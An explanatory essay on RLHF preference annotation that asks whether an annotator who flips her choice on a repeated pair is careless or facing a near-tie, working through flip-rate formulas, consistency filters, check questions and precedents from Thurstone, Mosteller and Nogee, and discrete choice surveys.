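# Does an inconsistent preference judgment show a careless annotator or a near-tie?

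## What a repeated comparison measures

Companies that build AI chatbots pay annotators to read a prompt and two responses to it (a *pair*) and say which response is better. The companies use many of these judgments to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that scores responses, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators sometimes see the same pair twice, and their second answer doesn't always match the first.

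Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. Response A gives five numbered steps. Response B gives much the same advice in a short paragraph, with a warning about bleach. An annotator picks A on Monday, then picks B when she sees the pair again on Thursday. A change of choice by the same annotator on the same pair is called a *flip*. The *flip rate* is the share of repeated pairs on which flips occur, for one annotator, one pair or a whole dataset. *Self-consistency* is one minus the flip rate.

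At least three things could explain the inconsistency. The annotator may have been careless on one of the two days, clicking without reading to finish the batch. She may instead have read both responses properly each time and found very little difference in value between them. That difference, as she sees it, is the *margin*, and a pair whose margin is close to zero is *near-indifferent* for her. Or she may have had no settled preference at all. Survey researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter a *non-attitude*. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a stark case in an existing dataset, where one annotator rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale, although these were ratings of single responses and not choices within a pair.

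### From judgments to scores

Reward models are usually based on the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score and makes the probability that A beats B a logistic function of A's score minus B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives a form in which each judgment adds a penalty of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w and r_l are the scores of the winning and losing response and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The penalty shrinks as the winner's score rises relative to the loser's.

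If both judgments in a flip enter the training data, one penalty pushes the margin up and the other pushes it down, and their sum is smallest when the margin is zero. The flip therefore pushes the reward model toward scoring the two responses equally, which is appropriate if the responses are close but not if the annotator wasn't reading.

Most preference datasets cannot contain flips. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that reward-model data typically compares any given response with another only once. Researchers who want to measure flips have to add repeated comparisons deliberately.

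### How repeats enter the work

The usual reason to repeat a comparison is quality control. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a company draws n pairs at random from an annotator's batch of N, adds a second copy of each, has the annotator label all N + n, and compares the first label with the second. Preference data has no answer key, so the company has few other ways to check its annotators. It can ask an expert to relabel a sample, but a mismatch may then reflect taste as much as effort, because two attentive people may legitimately prefer different responses. Repeating a pair avoids differences in taste between people because it compares the annotator only with herself.

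The time gap between the two showings matters because an annotator who remembers her first answer can repeat it. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the main archive of computational linguistics, more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported self-consistency on any labeling task. Fifteen of the 56 gave too little information to work out the gap, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two studied the effect of the gap, one with gaps of minutes to days and the other with gaps of one week to a month, and in both self-consistency fell as the gap grew. Either fading memory or real changes of mind would produce that pattern.

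Another design choice is whether to show the two responses in the same order on the repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of similarity ratings, reversed the order on its repeats. In a preference task, reversing the order also picks up position effects, so an annotator who always clicks on the left would choose a different response every time.

### The probability of a flip

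The plain Bradley-Terry model has no place for a careless annotator. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists the absence of annotator effects among its assumptions, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recovers the model from a more general one by fixing the scale of the random noise at 1, which amounts to giving everyone the same responsiveness. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use an extension that adds one number per annotator. With d for the margin between A and B, and s for the *annotator sensitivity*, the probability of choosing A is

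p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·d))

Sensitivity, s, measures how strongly an annotator's choices depend on the margin. When s = 0, the margin has no effect and the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. When s = 1, her choices follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Shejole and colleagues also allow negative values, down to −1, for an annotator who tends to pick the worse response.

Now show the pair twice, and assume that the two judgments are independent and that p stays the same. The annotator chooses A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with probability (1 − p)p. Either sequence is a flip, so

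probability of a flip = 2p(1 − p)

| Probability of choosing A (p) | Sensitivity times margin (s·d) | Probability of a flip | Expected self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

An annotator who prefers A strongly enough to choose it four times in five will still flip on nearly a third of repeats. The flip probability changes by only two percentage points between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, so it is hard to tell a faint preference from none by the flip rate. The flip probability cannot exceed one half under these assumptions, so an observed rate well above that over many repeats means that an assumption has failed, perhaps because the order of the responses changed or the annotator's view did. If the annotator remembers and copies her first answer on a fraction m of repeats, the flip probability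 falls to (1 − m)·2p(1 − p), and she looks more consistent than her preferences are.

Sensitivity and margin enter the formula only as a product. An inattentive annotator with s = 0.2, judging a pair with a wide margin, d = 2, has a product of 0.4, so p is about 0.6 and she flips 48% of the time. An attentive annotator with s = 1, judging a pair with a narrow margin, d = 0.4, has the same product and the same flip probability. Repeated judgments of one pair by one person cannot separate the two cases, however many there are. Shejole and colleagues show that their whole model has the same ambiguity. Doubling every score and halving every sensitivity leaves the probability of the data unchanged, so they have to fix the scale by convention. If all the workers share one set of underlying scores, they can then estimate scores and sensitivities jointly from many workers' choices, as could earlier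 methods that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reviews.

The flip rate also doesn't depend on the sign of the product. A worker with s = −1 has the same flip rate as a worker with s = 1, so someone who reliably picks the worse response on pairs with wide margins will easily pass a self-consistency check.

The same formula applies to an annotator whose preference depends on what catches her eye each time. Suppose she strongly favors the numbered steps on half of occasions and the warning about bleach on the other half. If the occasions are independent, her flip probability is 2p(1 − p), where p is now her average probability of choosing A, here 0.5. She therefore flips on half of repeats, as often as the random clicker and the careful reader who sees no difference.

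How strongly one flip suggests carelessness therefore depends on the pair. If an attentive annotator would choose A with probability 0.95, their chance of flipping is 0.095, while a random clicker's is 0.50. The clicker is about five times as likely to flip, so a flip is fair grounds for suspicion. If the attentive annotator would choose A with probability 0.6, their chance of flipping rises to 0.48, and a flip is almost worthless as evidence of carelessness. This is why companies test attention with *check questions*, which are pairs with a clear and known answer.

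### Self-consistency and agreement between annotators

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge the same hundred pairs of responses twice. Ana always prefers the shorter response and Ben always prefers the longer one. Each has a self-consistency of 100%, but their *agreement between annotators*, which is how often different people choose the same response, is zero.

The two quantities are easy to confuse, partly because the word "inconsistent" is used for both. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, is about several annotators who give conflicting preferences on the same comparison. Its method uses those conflicts to estimate each annotator's reliability, and Ana and Ben would look inconsistent by that standard.

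The Bradley-Terry model can describe variation between annotators or variation in one annotator's repeated judgments. In Sun and colleagues' main derivation, each annotator is deterministic. She adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator receives the pair, so no annotator would ever change her answer on a repeat. Sun and colleagues add that the same model follows if the randomness lies in the comparison itself, and 2p(1 − p) applies to a single person only in that version.

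Repeating a comparison with the same people can distinguish stable disagreement between them from inconsistency within each person, which one judgment per person cannot do. If 60% of people always choose A and 40% always choose B, one judgment per person gives a 60/40 split, and two people drawn at random agree 52% of the time. Both figures are the same if every person instead chooses A with probability 0.6 each time. But when people repeat the comparison, the flip rate is zero in the first case and 48% in the second.

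Abercrombie and colleagues combine self-consistency and agreement between annotators in a two-by-two grid. High self-consistency with low agreement suggests that people hold different but stable views, as Ana and Ben do. When both are high, the item is probably straightforward. When both are low, the item is ambiguous or difficult, or the labeling is poor. Low self-consistency with high agreement should be rare, because people who waver would have to match one another by luck or through a shared error.

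The grid is a sensible first sorting, but its low-low cell includes both hard items and poor work, which is another form of the confusion of s with d. The paper's own test of the grid was also disappointing. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four text-classification tasks (not preference pairs) twice, two weeks apart, and two experts marked items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts' marks did not explain the agreement figures, and the experts often disagreed about which mark to give.

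### Whether to drop the person, drop the pair or keep the judgment

A *consistency filter* is a rule that drops judgments, pairs or annotators when repeated judgments disagree. Which of these it should drop, if any, depends on what caused the disagreement.

If the cause is carelessness, all of the annotator's labels are suspect, including those on pairs that nobody repeated. Liu and colleagues use repeats to estimate what share of pairs an annotator judges carefully. Their model assumes that careful annotators are also sometimes inconsistent, but at the same rate on every pair, so an annotator whose batch has many near-ties will look less careful than she is. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) studied which actions people want from a household robot or similar machine. They had each of ten participants judge 20 scenarios twice, without marking the repeats. They treated self-consistency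 as a sign of reliability and gave less consistent participants less weight in the overall results. Participants could select several actions when they liked them equally, which should have removed some of the near-ties. Still, twenty repeats is a small number for rating a person. For a choice between two options with a true flip rate of 30%, the standard error of the measured rate would be about ten percentage points.

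Researchers who blame the pair for inconsistency remove close judgments instead of annotators. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare chatbot responses written with and without access to their personal details. Ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases. The other 24 were not necessarily reversals, since "about the same" was also an option. Participants were less consistent when their first answer had been "slightly better" than when it had been "much better". The researchers kept the annotators but dropped all the "slightly better" judgments, most of which had never been repeated. They built their model on the remaining 291 of the 673 judgments that stated a preference.

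There is also a case for keeping inconsistent judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak but measurable preference, and that training on it can be defensible. By the formula above, she would flip on 37.5% of repeats. Removing her, or the pair, would discard the evidence that the margin is small. But for non-attitudes, where there is no preference for the variation to reveal, they recommend exclusion or a lower weight.

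## The case that inconsistency exposes careless annotators

Preference data has no correct answers to check an annotator against, and attentive people can disagree. Those who read inconsistency as a sign of carelessness therefore conclude that the fairest check on an annotator's first judgment is her own second judgment of the same responses. To pass, she only has to read the responses and choose the one she likes each time.

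Liu and colleagues, who propose hiding repeated pairs in each annotator's batch, make this argument in the most detail. They worry that tired or unqualified annotators will answer at random to save effort if nobody checks, even if they didn't set out to cheat. The company can't find these annotators by studying the finished chatbot, because it trains the chatbot on many people's pooled labels, often mixed with AI-generated data, which hides any one person's bad labels.

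*ARTICLE* (2024) addresses a similar concern by scoring annotators on self-consistency for subjective labels such as offensiveness. If people from two warring countries label comments about the war, a company that scores annotators by their agreement with the majority will mark down those from whichever country supplied fewer annotators, however carefully they read. Scoring by self-consistency avoids this, and it doesn't require several people to label the same item. But *ARTICLE* counts more as inconsistency than different answers to a repeated pair. In its example, an annotator marks one attack on an ethnic group as highly offensive and a sharper attack on the same group as not offensive. These are different comments, so the annotator hasn't changed their answer to either one. Calling the annotator inconsistent depends on someone else judging the second attack to be sharper, which brings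 back some of the outside judgment that a true repeat avoids.

### Attention as a coin flip

Liu and colleagues describe each annotator by a number η (eta), the share of pairs that she judges carefully. On the rest she picks at random, and two random picks match half the time. Two careful judgments of the same pair usually match, but not always. With probability δ (delta), a careful annotator ends up guessing anyway, and half of those guesses differ from her first answer, so she flips with probability δ/2. Putting the careful and random pairs together gives

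expected self-consistency = η(1 − δ/2) + (1 − η)/2 = η(1 − δ)/2 + 1/2

An annotator who never pays attention matches herself 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their main simulations of annotators' pay. At that value, an annotator who is careful on every pair matches herself 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs matches herself 89% of the time. If the company repeats 100 pairs, it should see about 99 matches from the first annotator and 89 from the second, give or take three. That is usually enough to tell them apart. The company can also use the formula to estimate η from the number of matches.

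Low η and low sensitivity describe different kinds of carelessness. An annotator with low sensitivity responds weakly to every margin, while one with low η reads some pairs properly and ignores others. Liu and colleagues also assume that each annotator's η is the same for all pairs, so in their model an annotator is no more likely to skim two long essays than two short replies.

Under the formula, an annotator's attention is also the same both times she sees a pair. If her attention instead lapses independently each time, her answers match more often than chance only when she is careful both times, so η² replaces η. An annotator who is careful 80% of the time would then give the same answer on 81% of repeats, and a company using the original formula would conclude that she was careful only 64% of the time.

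### Why expert checks need so many pairs

The usual alternative is for an expert to relabel some of the annotator's pairs. Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest error any such test could achieve, even if it used the exact probability that a careful annotator would prefer each response. They found that on three public preference datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, a company would have to inspect between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator to bring the error down to a reasonable level. It would need far fewer on a fourth, Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. For an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly check could take several hundred expert judgments, and a company with the budget for that could pay the experts to label the data instead.

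Liu and colleagues took the preference probabilities behind these figures from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from human ratings of single responses for HelpSteer, and from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback. None of the figures come from repeated judgments.

Expert checks do badly on close pairs because careful labels and random labels look much alike there. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A, and let q be the same probability for the expert. Their expected rate of agreement is

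expected agreement with the expert = (1 + cη)/2

where c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) over the pairs. If p and q are both 0.7 on every pair, c is 0.16. An annotator who went from ignoring every pair to reading every pair would raise her agreement with the expert only from 50% to 58%.

The formula for self-consistency has the same form, with 1 − δ in place of c. Repeats are therefore more informative than expert checks when 1 − δ is larger than c. The number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/c², so if c is 0.16 and δ is 0.02, an expert would have to inspect about 37 times as many pairs as the annotator would have to repeat.

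Liu and colleagues tested this advantage by simulation, drawing matches and mismatches from their own formula 10,000 times for each setting. Repeats beat the best possible expert check over a wide range of sample sizes. No real annotator judged a pair twice, so the simulations show how well repeats would work if the formula were right, and the formula depends heavily on δ.

### One δ for every pair

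The formula uses the same δ for every pair, whatever its margin. Liu and colleagues consider this a benefit because the check's accuracy then doesn't depend on how many close pairs the batch contains.

The argument depends on interpreting a preference probability near one half, which is typical of PKU-SafeRLHF, as a sign of a divided population, in which about half of careful annotators prefer A, the other half prefer B, and each would give the same answer again. If so, comparing an annotator's answer with an expert's is a poor test of care, because the expert may belong to the other half, but checking whether the annotator gives the same answer twice is an excellent one.

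A probability near one half could also mean that each careful annotator is undecided. In that case, she flips with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this equal to δ/2 gives 1 − δ = (2p − 1)², which equals c for an expert with the same p, so repeats no longer have an advantage over expert checks.

The table shows how informative each check is about attention under the two interpretations, from 0 (no information) to 1. The expert has the same p as the annotator.

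| Probability of preferring A (p) | Expert check | Repeated pair, if people are divided but certain | Repeated pair, if each person is undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |

Real data presumably lies somewhere between the last two columns, and we can't tell where from one judgment per person. One example of a hard choice in Liu and colleagues' paper, taken from HelpSteer, does not look like a divided population. The prompt is "What is the history of the bed?", and both responses are single paragraphs that run from simple ancient platforms through medieval canopies to modern adjustable beds. Liu and colleagues are surely right that fully committed annotators might label this pair differently. But it's hard to believe that half of them firmly prefer the first paragraph and would pick it again next week.

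Liu and colleagues defend a small δ mostly by describing how careful people behave. An ideal annotator remembers her preferences exactly, so her δ is zero. A real one wavers a little, but should be consistent over time if she is fully committed to the task. This is plausible for many pairs, but they don't measure it.

A better defense is that the condition doesn't require δ to be tiny. If c is 0.16, repeats are more informative than an expert even when careful annotators flip 40% of the time. But this helps only if δ and c are unrelated. If annotators are undecided, the close pairs that make c small also make δ large.

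Liu and colleagues also varied δ from 0 to 0.20 in their simulations of pay on PKU-SafeRLHF, and the results changed only gradually. But even at 0.20, a careful annotator has quite firm preferences, flipping on 10% of repeats, which corresponds to choosing the same response about 95% of the time.

The choice of δ can affect whether an annotator is penalized. An annotator who reads every pair and chooses her favored response 92% of the time will flip on about 15% of repeats. A company that assumes δ = 0.02 will estimate that she was careful on only 71% of pairs, below the 80% that Liu and colleagues give as an example threshold for penalties.

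### Check questions

The company doesn't need to repeat pairs that have a clear answer, because it can use them as check questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets out two requirements for such questions. First, the answer must be clear, because if people split 50/50 on a question, the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. A constant δ hides this same problem when pairs are repeated. Second, check questions must look like ordinary pairs, or annotators can spot them and work carefully only on those.

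To find suitable pairs, the team ranks candidates by how far a reward model's predicted probability is from one half, and suggests that people then review the top-ranked pairs. This distance measures the reward model's confidence, not anyone's self-consistency. On most of the six datasets, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs.

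They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on the crowdwork site Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs and chose the safer response in each. Two of the nine were check questions, and an annotator who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line telling them which response to select. The remaining seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the team could measure work quality by accuracy on them.

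Annotators who passed the ordinary-looking checks scored 92.2% on the other seven pairs, and those who failed scored 81.1%. For the instructed checks, the scores were 90.3% and 83.3%. The team concludes that ordinary-looking checks are better at identifying good annotators.

The results support check questions in general, since people who failed them did worse elsewhere in both groups. The comparison between the two types is weaker, because a gap of 11 points is less than one question out of seven and each type had only 45 annotators. One of the instructed checks also told annotators to select a reply that listed ways to hurt a former partner, although their task was to choose the safer reply. A careful person could therefore fail that check by following the main instructions.

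The annotators who failed the checks scored 81% or 83% on the other pairs, far above the roughly 50% expected from random clicking. Someone clicking at random would pass both checks a quarter of the time, so two questions are too few to sort individuals reliably. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of check questions, or up to a hundred. None of their annotators judged the same pair twice, so the experiment can't show whether people who fail check questions also reverse their judgments more often.

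### Paying for consistency

A company that can measure consistency can tie pay to it. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. In one, the annotator gets a bonus if her answers match on at least a set number of repeated pairs. In the other, her pay rises in proportion to the share of repeated pairs on which her answers match. They measure each scheme by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing η directly.

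The shortfall arises because matches depend partly on luck and annotators dislike uncertain pay, so the company has to compensate them for the risk. With proportional pay, the shortfall shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of repeated pairs. With a bonus, it shrinks more slowly, as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 repeated pairs to 400 would cut the shortfall to a quarter of its size with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a bonus. The bonus does worse because, as the test becomes more precise, an annotator can reduce her effort until she is only just above the threshold, where bad luck can still cost her the bonus. However, according to Liu, Cai and colleagues, proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort annotators choose to make.

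Real annotators can raise their scores without paying more attention, which these models don't allow. Someone who always picks the longer response will match herself on every repeat without reading either one, and a payment for matches makes this rule more attractive. Check questions give some protection, as long as the longer response is sometimes the wrong answer. An honest annotator with many close pairs loses money for reporting her uncertain preferences, and she could earn more by adopting the same rule.

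### What happens when researchers drop inconsistent respondents

If inconsistent judgments come mainly from careless people, dropping those people should make the data less noisy. Health researchers have tried this in discrete choice experiments. These surveys ask people to choose between hypothetical options with varying features, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters.

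Laba, Brien and Jan (2012), in *Understanding rational non-adherence to medications*, asked 161 Australians which of two medications they would rather keep taking. The medications differed in eight features, including side effects, cost and the number of doses per day. Each person answered ten questions, one of which was an exact repeat, and 77% gave the same answer both times. The kappa statistic was 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Laba and colleagues left out the people who had changed their answers, they lost statistical power, but the relative sizes of their estimates stayed the same.

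The unchanged ratio doesn't show that the excluded answers were only noise, because excluding genuine preferences could produce the same result. Suppose that side effects matter twice as much as cost to everyone who reads the questions. If the people who flipped were clicking at random, their answers favored no feature, so including them would shrink both estimates by roughly the same proportion and keep the ratio close to two to one. If they were careful people who found the repeated choice difficult, their other answers would reflect the same ratio. Even people with different priorities could leave the average unchanged if their differences canceled out, or if the sample was too small to reveal them.

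A single repeated question is also a poor way to identify careless respondents. About 37 of the 161 respondents changed their answer. If all of them were clicking at random, then about 37 other random clickers passed by luck, and they would make up 30% of the 124 people who remained. The comparison therefore did not cleanly separate careless respondents from careful ones.

Another question in the survey suggests that many of the 37 were paying attention. It offered a choice in which one medication was plainly better, and 91% of respondents chose it. If the other 9% were clicking at random, a similar number of random clickers must have chosen correctly by luck, which puts random clickers at about 18% of the sample, or 29 people. Half of them, 14 or 15, would be expected to flip on the repeated question, which leaves about 22 flips from people who were reading. This is a rough calculation from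 one question per person, and a defender of the carelessness view could fairly reply that some people may have spotted the plainly better medication at a glance without bothering to weigh eight features on the harder question.

Laba and colleagues kept everyone in their final analysis. They doubted that the tests could detect irrational answers, and they worried about deleting valid preferences, an objection Lancsar and Louviere had raised earlier.

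Feng, Hole and colleagues (2018), in *An exploration of the non‐iterative time trade‐off method to value health states*, asked 6,618 people in the UK to choose between lives of different length and health. The survey had no repeated question, but it ended with a check question that offered a choice between ten years in full health and ten years with mild health problems. More than 90% answered correctly, and dropping the rest had a negligible effect on the results.

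Feng and colleagues also tried dropping people who had chosen the same option in all twelve main questions. In six of the eight versions of the survey, one option was always a life in full health, usually a shorter one, and between 7% and 23% of respondents chose it every time. Dropping the people who never varied their choice raised the estimated values of the health states in those versions by an average of 0.14, on a scale where 0 is being dead and 1 is full health. Someone who always chooses full health would pass any repeated question, so a consistency filter would have kept the people whose removal changed the results. Feng and colleagues suspect that some respondents were ignoring how long each life would last. But one person who always chose full health, even when it meant living only one more year, explained in a comment, "I believe full health is priceless."

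## The case that inconsistency marks close calls

An annotator who reads two responses carefully and finds them almost equally good has little reason to pick the same one twice. Some flips on close pairs therefore accurately reflect how small the difference is. Never seeing a flip on such pairs would be more concerning, because the annotator might be remembering her earlier answers or always picking the longer response.

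The view that inconsistent judgments mark close calls dates back to at least the 1920s, when psychologists used people's reversals to measure small differences. Economists later took up the method to study choices.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting samples or children's drawings. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) starts from the fact that one person judging the same pair on different occasions gives different answers. He proposed that the strength of the impression a sample makes on the judge varies from one occasion to the next around a most common value. He called this spread the sample's *discriminal dispersion*. The judge picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment, so the weaker sample wins more often when the two are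 closer in typical strength.

A researcher can therefore work backward from how often one sample wins to how far apart the two are. Thurstone's law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the most common impressions of the two samples, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much those impressions vary. x₁₂ is the proportion of wins for sample 1 converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The correlation r accounts for the fact that impressions can rise and fall together. For example, a judge in a generous mood may think better of both samples without changing which one is ahead.

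In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone considered good enough for coarse work, all dispersions are equal and r is zero. The distance is then 1.4142 times x₁₂, with one sample's dispersion as the unit. If a teacher prefers the first of two handwriting samples 60% of the time, they are 0.36 units apart, compared with 1.19 units if she prefers it 80% of the time. If she never reverses her preference, x₁₂ is infinite, and the researcher learns which sample is better but not by how much.

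The Bradley-Terry model makes the same move from proportions to distances, using a logistic curve in place of the normal one.

Equal proportions imply equal distances only if the dispersions are also equal. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example in which one distance is two-thirds of another, but the better sample wins 71% of the time in both cases because the samples that are further apart also vary more. Similarly, if an annotator's opinion of a poem varies more from day to day than their opinion of a factual answer, two poems could produce as many flips as two factual answers despite a wider margin between the poems.

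Thurstone derived his law for one person who judges each pair many times. He then extended it to a group whose members each judge a pair once, which is how companies usually collect preference data. He regarded this extension as an extra assumption, safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way". Liu and colleagues consider a group with such a split, where half the annotators firmly prefer one response and half firmly prefer the other. Thurstone's formula would put the two responses at the same point on the scale, although no annotator thinks they are close.

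### Mosteller and Nogee's dice games

A 1949 experiment at Harvard applied Thurstone's idea to choices about money. Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, set out to measure how much small sums were worth to different people. They used expected utility theory, in which a person averages the value of a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the gamble with the highest average. A person who follows the theory exactly never reverses a preference. Moscati, in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, a history of the experiment, explains that Mosteller and Nogee departed from the theory on this point and followed Thurstone. They counted a player as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

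Ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard played between February and May. Each received a dollar at the start of a session. The experimenters showed a player a poker-dice hand, and the player could refuse to bet or risk five cents on beating it with one roll of five dice. They told the players the odds, varied the prize from 2.5 cents to $5.07, and offered the same bets many times. According to *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955), players also had a card that showed whether each offer was better or worse than a fair bet. Following the card would have made a player perfectly consistent, but no player always chose the option with the higher average payoff.

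Khaw, Li and Woodford (2017), in *Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias*, reproduce the results for one player facing a hand that he had about an even chance of beating. As the prize increased, his acceptance rate rose gradually over a range of several cents. He accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.5 cents, slightly more than the 10 cents that would have made the bet fair. If he had followed expected utility theory exactly, he would have refused every offer below some prize and accepted every offer above it.

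Carelessness is a poor explanation for this player's reversals. Someone who ignored the offers would accept equally often whatever the prize. This player accepted more often as the prize rose, and he was least consistent when betting and refusing were worth about the same to him. The method could also detect choices with no such pattern. One man in the pilot study chose so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee couldn't derive a utility curve for him.

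Consistency was not always a sign of good judgment either. One player hardly ever bet against a particular hand, though he would bet against a hand that was harder to beat for the same prize or a smaller one. He later explained that the first hand felt unlucky. A company checking his repeated judgments on that hand would have found him very reliable.

The players also differed in which bets they found close. The Harvard Crimson reported in 1950 that the students insisted on fair odds while the guardsmen would bet on worse ones. An offer slightly below fair could have been an easy refusal for a student and a near-tie for a guardsman. Similarly, if one annotator reverses their choice on a pair, a company can't conclude that the pair is a near-tie for everyone.

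Mosteller and Nogee then tested whether these inconsistent choices contained useful information. They drew a utility curve for each player from the points where he was indifferent, and used it to predict his choices in more complicated bets involving two hands. They found the predictions were less accurate than they had hoped but went in the right direction. Davidson and colleagues considered the results inconclusive and complained that the paper didn't specify exactly what the predictions were. So the experiment is much better evidence that choices vary gradually with value than that the resulting scale is accurate.

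The experiment is an imperfect guide to annotators for two reasons. First, it lasted about four months, and pooling a player's choices over that time would produce a gradual curve even if he had a sharp cutoff that drifted from week to week. Second, Mosteller and Nogee could locate a player's point of indifference by changing the prize in small steps. A company can't adjust the quality of a chatbot's response in such small, measured steps, so it has no equally direct way to find the close pairs.

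Khaw and colleagues point out that in perception experiments, a person who compares the tilt of the same two lines several times won't always give the same answer, even though one answer is correct. Vision researchers define a person's *discrimination threshold* as the smallest difference in tilt that they judge correctly at least 75% of the time. By the formula for flips, a person at that threshold would change their answer on 37.5% of repeats, even while trying hard. Researchers trace this to random variation in how neurons respond to the same image. Khaw and colleagues propose that people's impressions of sums of money are imprecise in a similar way. Judging two essays involves much more than judging two lines, so these experiments make it plausible that attentive annotators flip but don't show how often they do.

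### Random utility theory

Economists call the general form of Thurstone's idea *random utility theory*. It divides the value of each option into a stable part and a random part that changes from one occasion to the next. A person chooses the option whose total is higher at the time. The result is Thurstone's model if the random parts follow a normal distribution, and the Bradley-Terry model if they follow a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided.

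For the two responses about red wine on a wool carpet, suppose an annotator's stable value is 1.0 for the numbered steps and 0.6 for the paragraph with the bleach warning. On Monday the steps strike her as especially clear. On Thursday she has just ruined a shirt with bleach, and the warning stands out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.4 means she chooses the steps about 60% of the time. She would reverse her choice on nearly half of repeats, even though her stable preference for the steps never changes.

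Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, turned this idea into testable conditions. They required that a person choose A over B more often than C over D exactly when the margin between A and B is larger than the margin between C and D. Someone who prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time should therefore prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. If an annotator's repeated choices broke this rule by more than chance allows, a stable value for each response plus random variation would not explain her flips.

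Davidson and Marschak also considered treating every reversal as a sign of indifference, but they expected this would make people appear indifferent to almost everything. The same problem applies to annotators, since one with a clear preference can still flip on nearly a third of repeats. A flip is therefore weak evidence that a pair is a near-tie, even if the annotator was reading carefully.

### Deleting answers that look irrational

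Researchers who run discrete choice experiments have argued about whether to delete respondents whose answers seem irrational. They often delete people who fail a test of non-satiation, which requires them to prefer more of a good thing to less. They also delete people who base every choice on a single feature, however much the other features vary. Neither test involves a repeated pair, but Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, criticized these deletions on grounds that also apply to flips.

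Their main concern is that researchers may throw out valid preferences. In a model based on random utility theory, people sometimes choose the option with the lower stable value, so the model may be able to accommodate an odd answer. If a researcher deletes that answer, the remaining data match the researcher's idea of a rational person better than they match the participants.

Dropping annotators who contradict themselves can also bias the sample, because their preferences may differ from those of annotators who stay consistent. Suppose 100 annotators care strongly about brevity and choose the shorter response in a repeated pair 95% of the time, while another 100 care only slightly and choose it 60% of the time. All of them read carefully. If a company drops everyone who changes their answer the second time, it will lose about 10 of the first group and 48 of the second. The first group will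 then make up nearly two-thirds of the annotators instead of half. The average chance of choosing the shorter response will rise from about 78% to 82%, though nobody's preferences have changed.

Finally, dropping inconsistent respondents reduces statistical power. In Laba and colleagues' medication survey, 23% of respondents changed their answer to the repeated question. If they were as informative as everyone else, dropping them would increase the standard errors by about 14%.

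Lancsar and Louviere don't claim that every strange answer reflects a real preference, and someone who wants to filter the data could reply that deleting random clicks causes none of these problems except a smaller sample. Researchers need to know why people gave strange answers to judge how often deletion removes valid ones.

In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) asked people to think aloud while completing a discrete choice experiment about health tests. Some people who failed the usual rationality checks gave sensible reasons for their choices. Some of them had turned down the option that looked better as described because they inferred something the question didn't state. Others assumed that a more expensive test would be higher quality, so they didn't treat high cost as purely a drawback. People who let one feature decide every choice did so because they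 cared a great deal about it, not to make the task easier.

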